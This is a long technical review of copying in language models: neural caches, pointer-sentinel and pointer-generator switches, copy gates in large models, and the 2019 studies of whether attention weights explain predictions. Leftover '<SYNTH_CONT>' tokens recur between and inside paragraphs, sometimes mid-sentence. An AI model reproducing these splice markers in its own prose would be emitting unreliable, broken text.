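Suppose a cache holds two words whose stored states have dot products of 2 and 0 with the current state. The weights are 65 and 35 percent when $\theta$ is 0.3, and 88 and 12 percent when $\theta$ is 1. The first weights suggest uncertainty and the second suggest confidence, even though the LSTM and the text are identical in both cases.

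Changing a positive $\theta$ to another positive value never changes which position is darkest, but it can change which word gets the most weight in the cache. Suppose one word occurs once with a dot product of 2 and another occurs three times with a dot product of 0. The repeated word gets 62 percent of the weight when $\theta$ is 0.3, but the single occurrence gets 71 percent when $\theta$ is 1.

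Real caches are larger, which flattens the weights further. In a cache of 500 words where all the other dot products are 0, one position needs a dot product of about 21 to take half of the weight at $\theta = 0.3$, and about 6 at $\theta = 1$. Verwimp and colleagues found that 0.3 gave the best perplexity for all their neural caches on WikiText-2. But 0.3 isn't a standard value, because dot products also grow with the length of the hidden states, which varies between models. Comparing the sharpness of two models' pictures requires taking this difference into account.

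The fixed $\lambda$ also affects how to read the weights. In the pointer sentinel model, a weight of 0.8 on "Yellen" adds 0.8 to its final probability. In a neural cache with $\lambda = 0.1$, the same weight adds only 0.08, which is still a large gain for a word that the LSTM alone gave a probability of 0.001. But the cache gets 10 percent of the total probability at every step, even when it contains nothing worth copying.

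### Deleting the word or deleting everything distant

Khandelwal and colleagues studied the cache as part of a larger series of ablations. They trained a three-layer LSTM, based on Merity and colleagues' 2017 design, normally on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, and altered the context only at test time. They repeated each experiment using three models with different random starting values.

They first shortened the context available to the LSTM. Its perplexity came within about 1 percent of its value with the full history once it had the last 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank or the last 250 on WikiText-2, which average about 200. Changing the model's size, or the number of steps over which errors were propagated in training, changed the perplexity but not this pattern. Context beyond 50 tokens did not improve predictions of words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text, and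 about ten tokens were enough for determiners such as "the". For rarer words, context beyond 200 tokens still helped.

Next they tested word order by shuffling or reversing a stretch of 20 tokens. This hurt the predictions badly if the stretch was among the last 20 tokens, and very little if it was further back. The order of the text as a whole mattered only within the last 50 tokens, as mentioned earlier.

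They then set the border between nearby and distant context at 50 tokens and sorted the words to be predicted into three groups: those that had occurred within the last 50 tokens, those that had occurred only further back, and those that had not occurred in the context at all. For the first two groups, they used a context of 300 tokens and compared the effects of deleting all distant context and deleting only the earlier occurrences of the word itself. In a separate experiment with the full history, they removed the neural cache. The table gives the increases in perplexity.

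| Change | Word occurred nearby | Word occurred only further back |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything beyond 50 tokens (Penn Treebank) | about 3.5% | 12% |
| Delete only the word's earlier occurrences (Penn Treebank) | almost 9% | 2% |
| Replace those occurrences with other words (Penn Treebank) | up to 14% | little change |
| Remove the neural cache (Penn Treebank) | 22% | 28% |
| Remove the neural cache (WikiText-2) | 32% | 53% |

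When the word to be predicted had appeared nearby, deleting it from the context hurt the LSTM's predictions more than deleting all of the distant text. When the word had appeared only in the distant text, deleting it alone did less harm than deleting the text around it too. Khandelwal and colleagues inferred that the LSTM copies words from nearby and predicts distant ones from a rough sense of the topic. The cache can copy distant words, which would explain why removing it hurts the prediction of those words most.

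### How well the inference holds up

Since the LSTM never trained on damaged text, some of the measured harm, and possibly much of it, may come from the input being unfamiliar. With only 13 tokens of context, its perplexity rose by 25 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues cite another LSTM, trained with 13 tokens of context, whose perplexity was only about 8 percent higher than with unlimited context. The two models also differed in other ways, so training on short contexts does not explain the whole gap.

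This worry applies mainly to the 9 percent figure for nearby words. Deleting a word from the last 50 tokens may leave an ungrammatical sentence right before the prediction, which alone could raise the loss. The 2 percent figure for distant words is, if anything, too high, so the claim that the LSTM made little use of those occurrences is fairly safe.

To test whether deletion did harm mainly by breaking the grammar, Khandelwal and colleagues also tried replacing the word, either with the placeholder for unknown words or with a word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. If broken grammar were the main problem, a well-matched replacement should have hurt predictions less than deletion. Instead, replacement raised perplexity by as much as 14 percent. The LSTM may have been copying and now copied the wrong word, but a wrong word close to the prediction could also mislead a model that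 was not copying. Deleting another nearby word of the same kind would have been a useful comparison. The group of uncopyable words doesn't provide one, because those words have no earlier occurrences to delete.

The small effect of deleting distant words shows that the LSTM did not depend on them, but not that its hidden state kept no trace of them. If we delete every distant "Yellen" from the story, "Fed" and "Janet" are still there, and they may be enough for the LSTM to predict about as well as before. The figure is also an average over many kinds of words, so strong copying of a few names could be too rare to affect it noticeably.

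Removing the cache is the cleanest of these tests because it changes neither the text nor the LSTM. Its result for distant words agrees with the results of the deletions. It also shows that the LSTM alone is far from copying everything it could, even at short range, since predictions of nearby words were 22 percent worse on the Penn Treebank without the cache.

The cache finds distant words by comparing hidden states, which supposedly hold only a rough topic. This can work because the cache stores the name separately, so the current hidden state only has to resemble the state that came before the name. An LSTM that can no longer produce "Yellen" may still recognise a place where "Yellen" would fit.

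### Peaked and flat pictures

Khandelwal and colleagues published four pictures of the cache's weights, showing two successes and two failures. One success comes from a Wikipedia article about a storm. The passage ends with a hurricane watch extending to "La Fortuna", which it also names near the start. The weight is concentrated in a small, bright region of the picture. The other success comes from a business story that quotes a Mr. Calloway near the beginning and again at the end.

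In the failures, pale shading covers much of the passage. One of them ends with people hiding "for about two hours", and "hours" does not appear earlier in the passage. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the cache's distribution is peaked when the cache contains the right word and flat when it doesn't. They suggest letting the model ignore the cache when the distribution is flat, which is close to what the sentinel does.

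The suggestion is reasonable, but four chosen passages are weak evidence for it. The paper does not report how often a peaked distribution favoured the right word. A peaked distribution can also favour the wrong word, as it did for a closely related model in the picture of "gen. douglas" in the previous section.

When a word is not in the cache, its copy probability is zero whether the weights are peaked or flat, so the flatness of the picture doesn't show how much the cache harmed the missing word. The word's final probability is always $1-\lambda$ times what the LSTM gave it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this raises perplexity on such words by 11 percent. They made up about 36 percent of the words in the Penn Treebank experiment and 20 percent in the WikiText-2 one. The shape of the distribution matters more for generated text, where a cache peaked on one wrong word gives that word all of the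 cache's share of the probability.

Grave and colleagues had already seen the drawback of a fixed $\lambda$ on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels whose last word the model has to predict. In more than 83 percent of the development passages, that word occurs earlier in the passage, and the cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, the last word occurs earlier in only 14 percent of the passages, and the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. No single $\lambda$ was best for both sets, and the researchers proposed computing it from the hidden state.

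### A cache that depends on the word

Verwimp and colleagues took a different route and let the cache's share depend on the word that the model is scoring. They split the training text into $N$ documents and calculated how evenly each word is spread over them:

$$\lambda_w = 1 + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(j \mid w)\, \log P(j \mid w)}{\log N}$$

Here $P(j \mid w)$ is the fraction of the word's occurrences that fall in document $j$. A word that occurs in only one document has a weight of 1, and a word spread evenly across all documents has a weight of 0. "Bilingual" gets 0.910 and "the" gets 0.019. The model multiplies this weight by a constant to get the cache's share for that word, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A second change leaves words with a low weight out of the cache.

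Neither change alone improved the neural cache on WikiText-2. Together, in a cache that held 2,000 words, they lowered perplexity to 66.2, from 69.6 for the ordinary neural cache. The cut-off of 0.2 excluded only 222 different words, but these made up more than half of the test text. A picture of this cache would have no shading on most function words, because the cache does not store them.

Even this improved cache usually made the right word less likely. It matched or beat the LSTM's probability for 25.1 percent of all words, and for 43.5 percent of the words with a weight above 0.2. Average perplexity still improved because the gains on a minority of words were large. A few pictures of successful cases can easily make the cache seem to help more often than it does.

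### The same ablations on transformers

Transformers can reach every earlier position in their context through attention, so the LSTM results may not apply to them. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, also dealt with the problem of damaged text. They trained a separate model from scratch for each kind of damage, using the GPT-2 architecture and Wikipedia text, and tested each model on context with the same damage. Their measure is the share of the benefit of distant context that the damage removes:

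$$A = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

The three losses are for models with damaged distant context, full distant context, and no distant context. A value of 0 means that the damage removed nothing useful.

Going from 256 to 768 tokens of context lowered the transformer's perplexity by only about 4 percent. When at least 256 intact tokens stood between the altered text and the prediction, shuffling all of the distant words removed 84 percent of this benefit, while shuffling whole sentences removed only 14 percent. The transformer was evidently using local word order at distances where word order had not affected the LSTM. Replacing the distant text with an earlier part of the same article, usually on the same topic, removed 69 percent of the benefit, so the rough topic cannot account for most of it. Keeping only names, dates and quantities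 preserved about two thirds. That would fit copying, although names also carry information about the topic.

O'Connor and Andreas also ran the test the way it was done in 2018, damaging the text only at test time. Deleting whole classes of words then had a large effect, even when models trained on text without those words had lost almost nothing. This confirms that test-time deletions can exaggerate the importance of the deleted words, but it gives no reason to doubt small effects such as the 2 percent for distant words in the LSTM.

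Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) came closer to the original experiment on copying in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, which tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens, on old books. Average perplexity stopped improving once the context was longer than about 2,000 tokens. But when a word had last occurred further back than that, deleting its distant occurrences raised the model's perplexity on that word. The deletion made no difference if the word also occurred within the last 2,000 tokens.

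Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model relies only on the most recent occurrences. The model could also use the distant ones when the nearer ones are missing, and deleting both would test for that. In one book, Sun and colleagues changed a chapter title about 2,300 tokens back from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V". The loss on the "V" of the next title, which was still "Chapter V", rose by more than 10. An average over all tokens would not show such a case.

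Two recent papers measure how much context current language models need. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took predictions that models such as LLaMA-3-8B made correctly and with confidence, and looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that still produced them. They blocked attention to the earlier tokens instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 percent of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. This result excludes predictions that were wrong or made with low confidence, and the models may still have used distant text for predictions they could have made without it.

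In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) tested word order again by measuring how well Llama-3.1-8B predicts a 30-token passage after up to 1,024 tokens of intact or shuffled context. Across ten collections of text in several languages, the extra benefit of intact order per added token fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance, with no break at 50 tokens or anywhere else. This test shuffled the entire context, including nearby words. In a second test, closer to the 2018 one, he shuffled only a distant stretch. The effect then faded faster but stayed above zero throughout. An effect that small might have gone undetected in the LSTM experiments, so the 50-token border may be partly due to their limited sensitivity.

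Barenholtz also removed one earlier sentence at a time. This worsened the prediction in about 90 percent of cases at short range and in 55 to 60 percent beyond 500 tokens. Removals that had only random effects would worsen it about half the time, so the figure beyond 500 tokens is only slightly above chance.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) contains the most direct modern test of copying. The test uses pairs of tokens that are rare in the training text but occur more than once in the same document, mostly parts of names and technical terms. Brösamle measured the loss on the second token of a repeated pair, then measured it again after replacing all earlier occurrences of the pair with random tokens. The difference shows how much the earlier occurrences helped the model predict that token.

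An ordinary transformer with 834 million parameters predicted these tokens very well even when their last occurrence was thousands of tokens back. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent model with a fixed-size state, got much worse with distance. Yet even at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the earlier occurrences lowered its loss by 0.7, which roughly doubles the probability of the right token. For the 2018 LSTM, the corresponding effect at 50 to 300 tokens was about 0.02. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Brösamle chose rare pairs in which the first token is a strong cue for the second. Still, the newer result suggests that a fixed-size state can probably keep more than the topic of distant text.

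## The copy switch in a news summariser

The models described so far copy from the text they are continuing. A summariser can copy from the article it reads into the summary it writes. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) presents one such summariser, the pointer-generator network. At each step, a gate divides the prediction between copying words from the article and generating them from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 words. See and colleagues call this gate a soft switch and write it as $p_{\text{gen}}$, the probability of generating.

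The network was trained on 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles average 781 tokens, and the reference summaries published with them average 56. The network reads only the first 400 tokens of each article, which saved time and improved the summaries, since news stories put the important facts first.

### One attention, two routes into the summary

An LSTM reads the article in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_i$ for each word. A second LSTM writes the summary. At step $t$ its hidden state $s_t$ gives every article word a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

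$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b)\right)$$

The network uses these weights twice. They are the pointer's copy probabilities, and they also produce a weighted average of the article's hidden states, the context vector $h^*_t = \sum_i a_i h_i$. The vocabulary distribution is computed from $s_t$ and $h^*_t$ together. The gate depends on both of these and on $x_t$, the vector of the previous summary word:

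$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma\left(w_h^\top h^*_t + w_s^\top s_t + w_x^\top x_t + b_{\text{ptr}}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The final probability $P(w)$ of a word is the usual mixture of the vocabulary distribution $P_{\text{vocab}}$ and the copy distribution, with $p_{\text{gen}}$ as the gate.

The gate adds 1,153 parameters to a network of 21.5 million. Unlike the sentinel, it does not take attention away from the words. The article stays in place while the network summarises it, so the gate avoids a problem that Merity and colleagues had raised, that a separate gate would have to retain information about which words are about to leave the window.

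The network tended to repeat itself, so See and colleagues added coverage, a running total $c_i$ of the attention each article word has received, and fed it into the attention scores. An extra loss, $\sum_i \min(a_i, c_i)$, penalises the network for attending to the same words again.

The network still draws on the article when it "generates", because the context vector feeds the vocabulary distribution. See and colleagues illustrate this with a summary that begins "Germany beat Argentina". To produce "beat", which the article does not contain, the network may attend to "victorious" and "win". Setting the gate to 1 would therefore block copying but leave the influence of the context vector, whereas in the pointer sentinel model it would leave only the LSTM.

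The meaning of an attention weight therefore depends on the gate. The weight works as a pointer weight when $p_{\text{gen}}$ is near 0 and as a soft attention weight when $p_{\text{gen}}$ is near 1. The next section describes the dispute over how well soft attention weights explain an output.

A summariser can also copy a great deal through the second route. In *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers with and without a pointer on the same news data. They split rare words into pieces so both versions could spell any name. In the version without a pointer, 99.6 percent of the output words occurred in the article. Many were common words that any article contains, but 45 percent of the output sentences were exact copies of article sentences. This version scored 39.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures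 word overlap with the reference summary, and the version with a pointer scored 40.0.

The pointer had made a larger difference for See and colleagues, whose vocabulary consisted of whole words. Without the pointer, their network scored 31.3 and printed a placeholder for the name of Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's newly elected president. The network also turned his promise to thwart criminals who contributed to the country's instability into a plan to "destabilize nigeria's economy". Adding the pointer raised the score to 36.4, and adding coverage raised it to 39.5.

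### What the switch showed

Unlike those of the pointer sentinel model, the pictures in *Get To The Point* shade each word of the summary by $p_{\text{gen}}$ and each word of the article by the total attention it received while the network wrote the summary. A dark word in the article may have received its attention at steps where the network was mostly generating, so the shading does not show that the network copied it.

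See and colleagues found that $p_{\text{gen}}$ averaged about 0.30 early in training and rose to 0.53 by the end, but averaged only 0.17 when the trained network summarised new articles. They attributed the drop to the loss of the guidance the network gets in training, where it always continues the reference summary. At test time it continues its own output. Copying probably sustains itself, because the article has an obvious next word after the network has copied several words in order, but often not after an editor's paraphrase. The average $p_{\text{gen}}$ therefore depends on the text the network is continuing as well as on the network.

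The gate was highest at the beginnings of sentences, at the joins between fragments from different parts of the article, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. See and colleagues describe these as moments of uncertainty. They also found that whole sentences copied from the article made up 35 percent of the network's output, compared with 1.3 percent of the reference summaries.

The network adds far fewer words of its own than the one in six that a gate of 0.17 might suggest. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, measured both quantities on the released network. The gate averaged 0.185, but only 0.13 percent of the output words were absent from the article, so treating the gate as the share of new words would overstate that share more than a hundredfold. They then trained the network further with grammatical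 labels and a penalty on unnecessary copying. The average gate rose to 0.274 and the share of new words to 0.21 percent. The share of sentences that did not occur in the article rose from 69 to 83 percent, so the extra generation mainly produced new arrangements of the article's words.

### Which words the network generates

Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, tested the remarks about uncertainty and sentence boundaries on complete test sets. They used the released network for the CNN/Daily Mail articles and trained a second one on XSum, where the summary is a news article's opening sentence and the source is the rest, which leaves much less to copy. They recorded the gate and both distributions for every output token.

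They measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one word and 1 means it is spread evenly over the vocabulary. They also fitted linear models to predict the gate from features of each token. Each percentage in the table is the share of the gate's variance that one set of features explains on its own. The sets overlap, so the shares cannot be added together.

| | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
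|---|---|---|
| Average gate | 0.204 | 0.828 |
| Correlation with entropy of the vocabulary distribution | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Correlation with entropy of the copy distribution | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Variance explained by the two entropies | 27% | 48% |
| Variance explained by part of speech | 59% | 23% |
| Variance explained by place in the sentence's structure | 20% | 5% |

The negative correlations mean that the network tends to generate when the vocabulary distribution is certain. If high gate values reflect uncertainty, it must be uncertainty about what to copy, and gate values are only weakly related to that on CNN/Daily Mail. Some of the tokens that contribute to this relationship, such as "has" and "sterling" in a story about a footballer, occur several times in the article. Wilber and colleagues suggest that generation may break ties when the pointer could continue from more than one place.

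Part of speech predicts the gate much better. The network computes $p_{\text{gen}}$ before it selects a word, so its hidden state must already carry information about the kind of word that comes next. The gate tends to be low for currency symbols and proper nouns, and high for commas, colons and especially full stops. Sentence-final punctuation had an average gate of 0.915 and accounted for 92 percent of all tokens with a gate above 0.95. It made up 5 percent of the output but received 22 percent of the total gate weight. Excluding it lowers the average gate from 0.204 to about 0.17.

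Wilber and colleagues checked whether a high gate at a full stop shows that the network is ending a sentence earlier than the article does. They looked at the last five tokens of each output sentence, including the full stop. The same five tokens occurred in the article in 52 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the reference summaries. So about half the time, the network generated a full stop where the article had one, and the high gate did not indicate an early ending. Reference summaries often end a sentence where the article continues, which is probably why the network learned to generate full stops from the vocabulary distribution.

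The network trained on XSum does not treat punctuation this way. It generates nearly everything and copies mainly names, such as the Smiler, a rollercoaster, and the openings of quotations. A gate of 0.5, which would be unusually high for an ordinary word in a CNN/Daily Mail summary, would be unusually low in an XSum one. Yet even on XSum, the words the network generates are mostly ones that appear in the article. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, 81 percent of the words written by a pointer-generator trained on XSum also appeared in the article.

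### Forcing the network to generate

These correlations leave open whether the network copies because it cannot paraphrase or only because copying is the easier option. To find out, Wilber and colleagues raised the gate of the CNN/Daily Mail network while it wrote, replacing each value with

$$p^* = p_{\min} + (1-p_{\min})\, p_{\text{gen}}$$

This narrows the gate's range from [0, 1] to [$p_{\min}$, 1]. One of the randomly chosen articles reports that the 20-year-old footballer Raheem Sterling is not ready to sign a new contract with Liverpool and has scored six goals that season.

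| $p_{\min}$ | Gate where it had been 0.17 | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | Copied sentences, the first of them cut short; all the facts are right |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.38 and 0.59 | The same first two sentences, with the second repeated |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | "Deal" replaces "contract" and "scored" replaces "managed"; one sentence gives him six goals and the next gives him three |
| 1 | 1 | An unrelated fixture between the Manchester clubs, a striker with four goals, a 19-year-old with three, and an invitation to click for more football news |

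The reference summary for this article ends with a similar invitation to click, so the network presumably learned the phrase from its training summaries.

At a $p_{\min}$ of 0.5, the vocabulary distribution had more than half of the weight at every step, but the summary contained no new wording. One reason is that a concentrated pointer can determine the output even when the vocabulary distribution has more weight. In an invented example, the pointer puts 0.9 on "contract" and nothing on "deal", while the vocabulary distribution gives "deal" 0.5 and "contract" 0.2. "Contract" has the higher combined probability until the gate reaches 0.75. With an original gate of 0.17, the model would therefore output "contract" at a $p_{\min}$ of 0.5 and "deal" at 0.75. A synonym can thus appear suddenly at a high setting even though the vocabulary distribution gave it the higher probability all along.

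The vocabulary distribution may also have predicted the article's next word, as it must have done in the summariser without a pointer. For another article, about a speed camera aimed at someone's front door, the summary at 0.75 still began with a long run of the article's words.

When $p_{\min}$ is 1, the pointer contributes nothing, and the article affects the summary only through the context vector. The speed camera summary then keeps "two years" but no longer mentions the camera. The summary of a third article, a profile of the fashion model Bella Hadid, describes an unnamed 33-year-old with a new album.

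These failures may exaggerate how little the network can do without copying, because the pointer also affects what the vocabulary distribution learns. If $z_w$ is the score of the correct word in the vocabulary softmax, the mixture formula gives the strength with which training raises it:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(w)}{\partial z_w} = \frac{p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)}{P(w)}\,\bigl(1-P_{\text{vocab}}(w)\bigr)$$

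The fraction is the share of the word's probability that came from the vocabulary distribution. For a name with a gate of 0.1, a vocabulary probability of 0.05 and a copy probability of 0.9, it is 0.006. The vocabulary distribution therefore gets less than a hundredth of the training on that name that it would get without a pointer. If the pointer is turned off after training, the network has to predict names from a vocabulary distribution that was hardly trained on them.

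Wilber and colleagues conclude that the network can swap in synonyms and cut sentences at sensible places, but lacks the understanding of meaning that a faithful paraphrase requires. Three altered summaries of each kind would be weak evidence for this on their own. The XSum network is better evidence because it generates most of its output without interference. In its summary of an article about an accident on the Smiler, firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article described the rescue in the past tense.

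A gentler intervention on the CNN/Daily Mail network had already produced more new wording. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) changed how the network chooses among candidate summaries, lowering a candidate's score if its average gate is below 0.4. They did not change the gate itself. In a trial on 500 articles, the average gate rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. On the full test set, the share of 25-word sequences that came straight from the article fell from 28.7 to 3.9 percent, while ROUGE-1 dropped from 38.8 to 36.2.

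Such a small change in the average can break up so much copying because a 25-word copy requires 25 uninterrupted steps. Weber and colleagues suspect that an occasional high gate value interrupts the run and lets attention jump to another part of the article. One of their example summaries condenses a story about photographs of detainees, using the new words "orders" and "says". The article says the photographs will not become public right away, but the summary says they "may have been made public right away".

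### False sentences made of copied words

A low gate does not guarantee accuracy either. When Chawla and colleagues asked three people to check each of 100 summaries from the released network, at least two of the three found factual errors in eight summaries. One article mentions that Senator Rand Paul announced his run for president in Louisville, Kentucky. It later says that the shadow of Michael Brown, whom a police officer had shot, would loom over an election in Ferguson, Missouri. The third sentence of the summary begins "in louisville, kentucky," and continues with "the shadow of michael brown", which places the events in the wrong state.

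Chawla and colleagues call this the shunting effect. The attention jumps from one sentence to another at a word that occurs in both, in this case a comma, and continues from there. The attention formula suggests how this can happen. At a given step, the scores of two article words differ only through their hidden states $h_i$, so two commas with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same attention. Every word after the jump can be copied exactly, and a plot of the gate would not show that the summary sentence is false.

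The position with the most attention is not always the source a person would identify. Shen and colleagues marked by hand which source words corresponded to the words of 100 short news summaries. The word the pointer attended to most matched these marks 43.5 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 51.2 percent when they recalculated the weights after the network had chosen its word, because the network cannot have copied that word from a position that holds a different one. Some of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable, because people also linked reworded pairs such as "closure" and "closes", which a pointer that copies exact words cannot connect.

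### Copy switches in large language models

Current language models split rare words into pieces, so they can write any name without a pointer. Researchers now add copy switches to large models mostly to keep answers close to a supplied document, and several of these switches need no training.

*LargePiG* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses a transformer's own attention weights, averaged over its heads, as the copy distribution. It sets the copy probability by comparing the last layer's prediction with predictions computed from slightly earlier layers. The method assumes that predictions of words such as "of" settle early, while those of names and dates keep changing, so a larger difference gives a higher copy probability. A high copy probability therefore means that the late layers changed the prediction, whether or not the document contains the right word.

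Legal writing often requires exact wording. In *CoCoLex*, Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025) added a copy switch to two language models with 7 billion parameters and tested it on five collections of legal questions and documents. The copy distribution comes from a lookup much like the neural cache. The gate is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the scaled entropy of the model's vocabulary distribution, smoothed over recent steps. The correlation that Wilber and colleagues found in a trained gate therefore holds here by definition, and the gate does not depend on whether the lookup found a good match.

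This formula also keeps the gate high. Even when a model gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability, the gate is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 splits its probability equally between ten words, $H$ is about 0.22 and the gate is still 0.80. Nevertheless, Santosh and colleagues report that the switch made answers more correct and more faithful to the documents than ordinary decoding did, and worked better than a fixed gate.

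Godey and Artzi's transformers learn their switch from the start of training, as the news summariser did. In a model with 135 million parameters, copying receives about 9 percent of the weight on average, after the sink's share goes back to the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi also tried See and colleagues' gate in the same model. It lowered perplexity from 16.34 to 15.94, almost as much as their own design, which lowered it to 15.85.

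They then tested whether heavy use of the switch means that copying helps. First they stopped the copying component's error signal from reaching the rest of the network. Copying fell to under 4 percent of the weight, and only a quarter of the improvement in loss remained. In a second experiment, they trained models to predict single bytes instead of tokens, which reduces the vocabulary to 257 entries. Copying received 11 percent of the weight, slightly more than in the token model, but the loss was no better than without a copying component.

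## The 2019 tests of attention as explanation, applied to pointers

When a picture of a model's attention shows "Yellen" in dark shading, a reader may conclude that the model predicted the name because it attended to that word. In 2019 several research groups tested whether such conclusions hold for soft attention, which uses its weights to average hidden states rather than to copy words. A pointer passes some of these tests because of how it is built and fails others completely.

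An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its explanations may sound right without describing what the model computed.

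An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard dataset for this task, words about animals and the outdoors are more common when the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can score well by looking for those words alone. A faithful explanation of such a model would highlight them and puzzle most readers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attention of an LSTM model only loosely matched the words that people had highlighted as reasons.

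A picture of a model's attention can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. The pointer sentinel model attended to "gen. douglas" when the next word was "noriega", and the picture still showed which word the pointer had supplied.

### Moving and removing attention in classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on models in which an LSTM reads a text in both directions, soft attention averages the hidden states and an output layer makes the prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

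"Attention is not Explanation" measured a word's importance by its gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and by how much the output changed without the word. It then compared each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, $\tau$ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out. A value of 0.37 means that two rankings put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, $\tau$ was only about 0.1.

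Agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks when a simpler network that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to $\tau$. But noise alone would not explain why gradients and leaving words out usually agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, attention was highest on the word "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this by only 0.006. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering. For this review, they found weights that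 were highest on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01.

"Attention is not Explanation" measured the difference between two sets of attention weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by close to the maximum but barely changed the prediction. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model identified as diabetic. In these, a few telling words seem to determine the prediction, and moving attention away from those words changed it.

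The formula for a yes-or-no prediction shows how such swaps are possible:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i\,(\theta \cdot h_i)\Big)$$

Each word contributes a single number, $\theta \cdot h_i$, and attention averages these numbers. Suppose the LSTM has carried the review's negative tone to every position, so that the number is −5 at "waste" and −4.5 at "was". Moving all the attention from "waste" to "was" raises the predicted probability that the review is positive only from 0.007 to 0.011. The model can still read the verdict from the state at "was", although the word itself has nothing to do with the verdict.

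Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of moving them. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set the weights to zero one at a time, largest first, and rescaled the rest each time, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks the hidden states by importance, the class should change after few removals.

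Many attention weights often had to be removed before the model's predicted class changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, 8 to 12 percent of texts changed class when the highest weight was removed but not when a random one was. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the class. Removing weights in order of attention, highest first, usually took fewer removals than removing them at random, but ranking them by gradient often took fewer still. In every model where a network combined neighbouring words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

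The results depended heavily on how many neighbouring words that network could use. When each state depended only on its word and the two neighbours on either side, the class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent network. When each state depended on its word alone, ranking by attention generally did at least as well as ranking by gradient. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent networks spread the information about the class over many hidden states, which also fits Jain and Wallace's results with and without an LSTM.

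### A reply and a deception

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from the rankings but objected to the swaps. No trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had cut the attention layer off from the parameters that compute it and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same average. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, so another explanation does not make it false.

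"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the tasks needed learned attention at all. On one set of news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. Changing the weights tells us little about attention if they hardly affect performance, so the paper dropped the two news tasks. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

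They then trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, it scored as well as the original, and the average divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.405. So a trained model can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, but the separate searches had made this look easier than it is.

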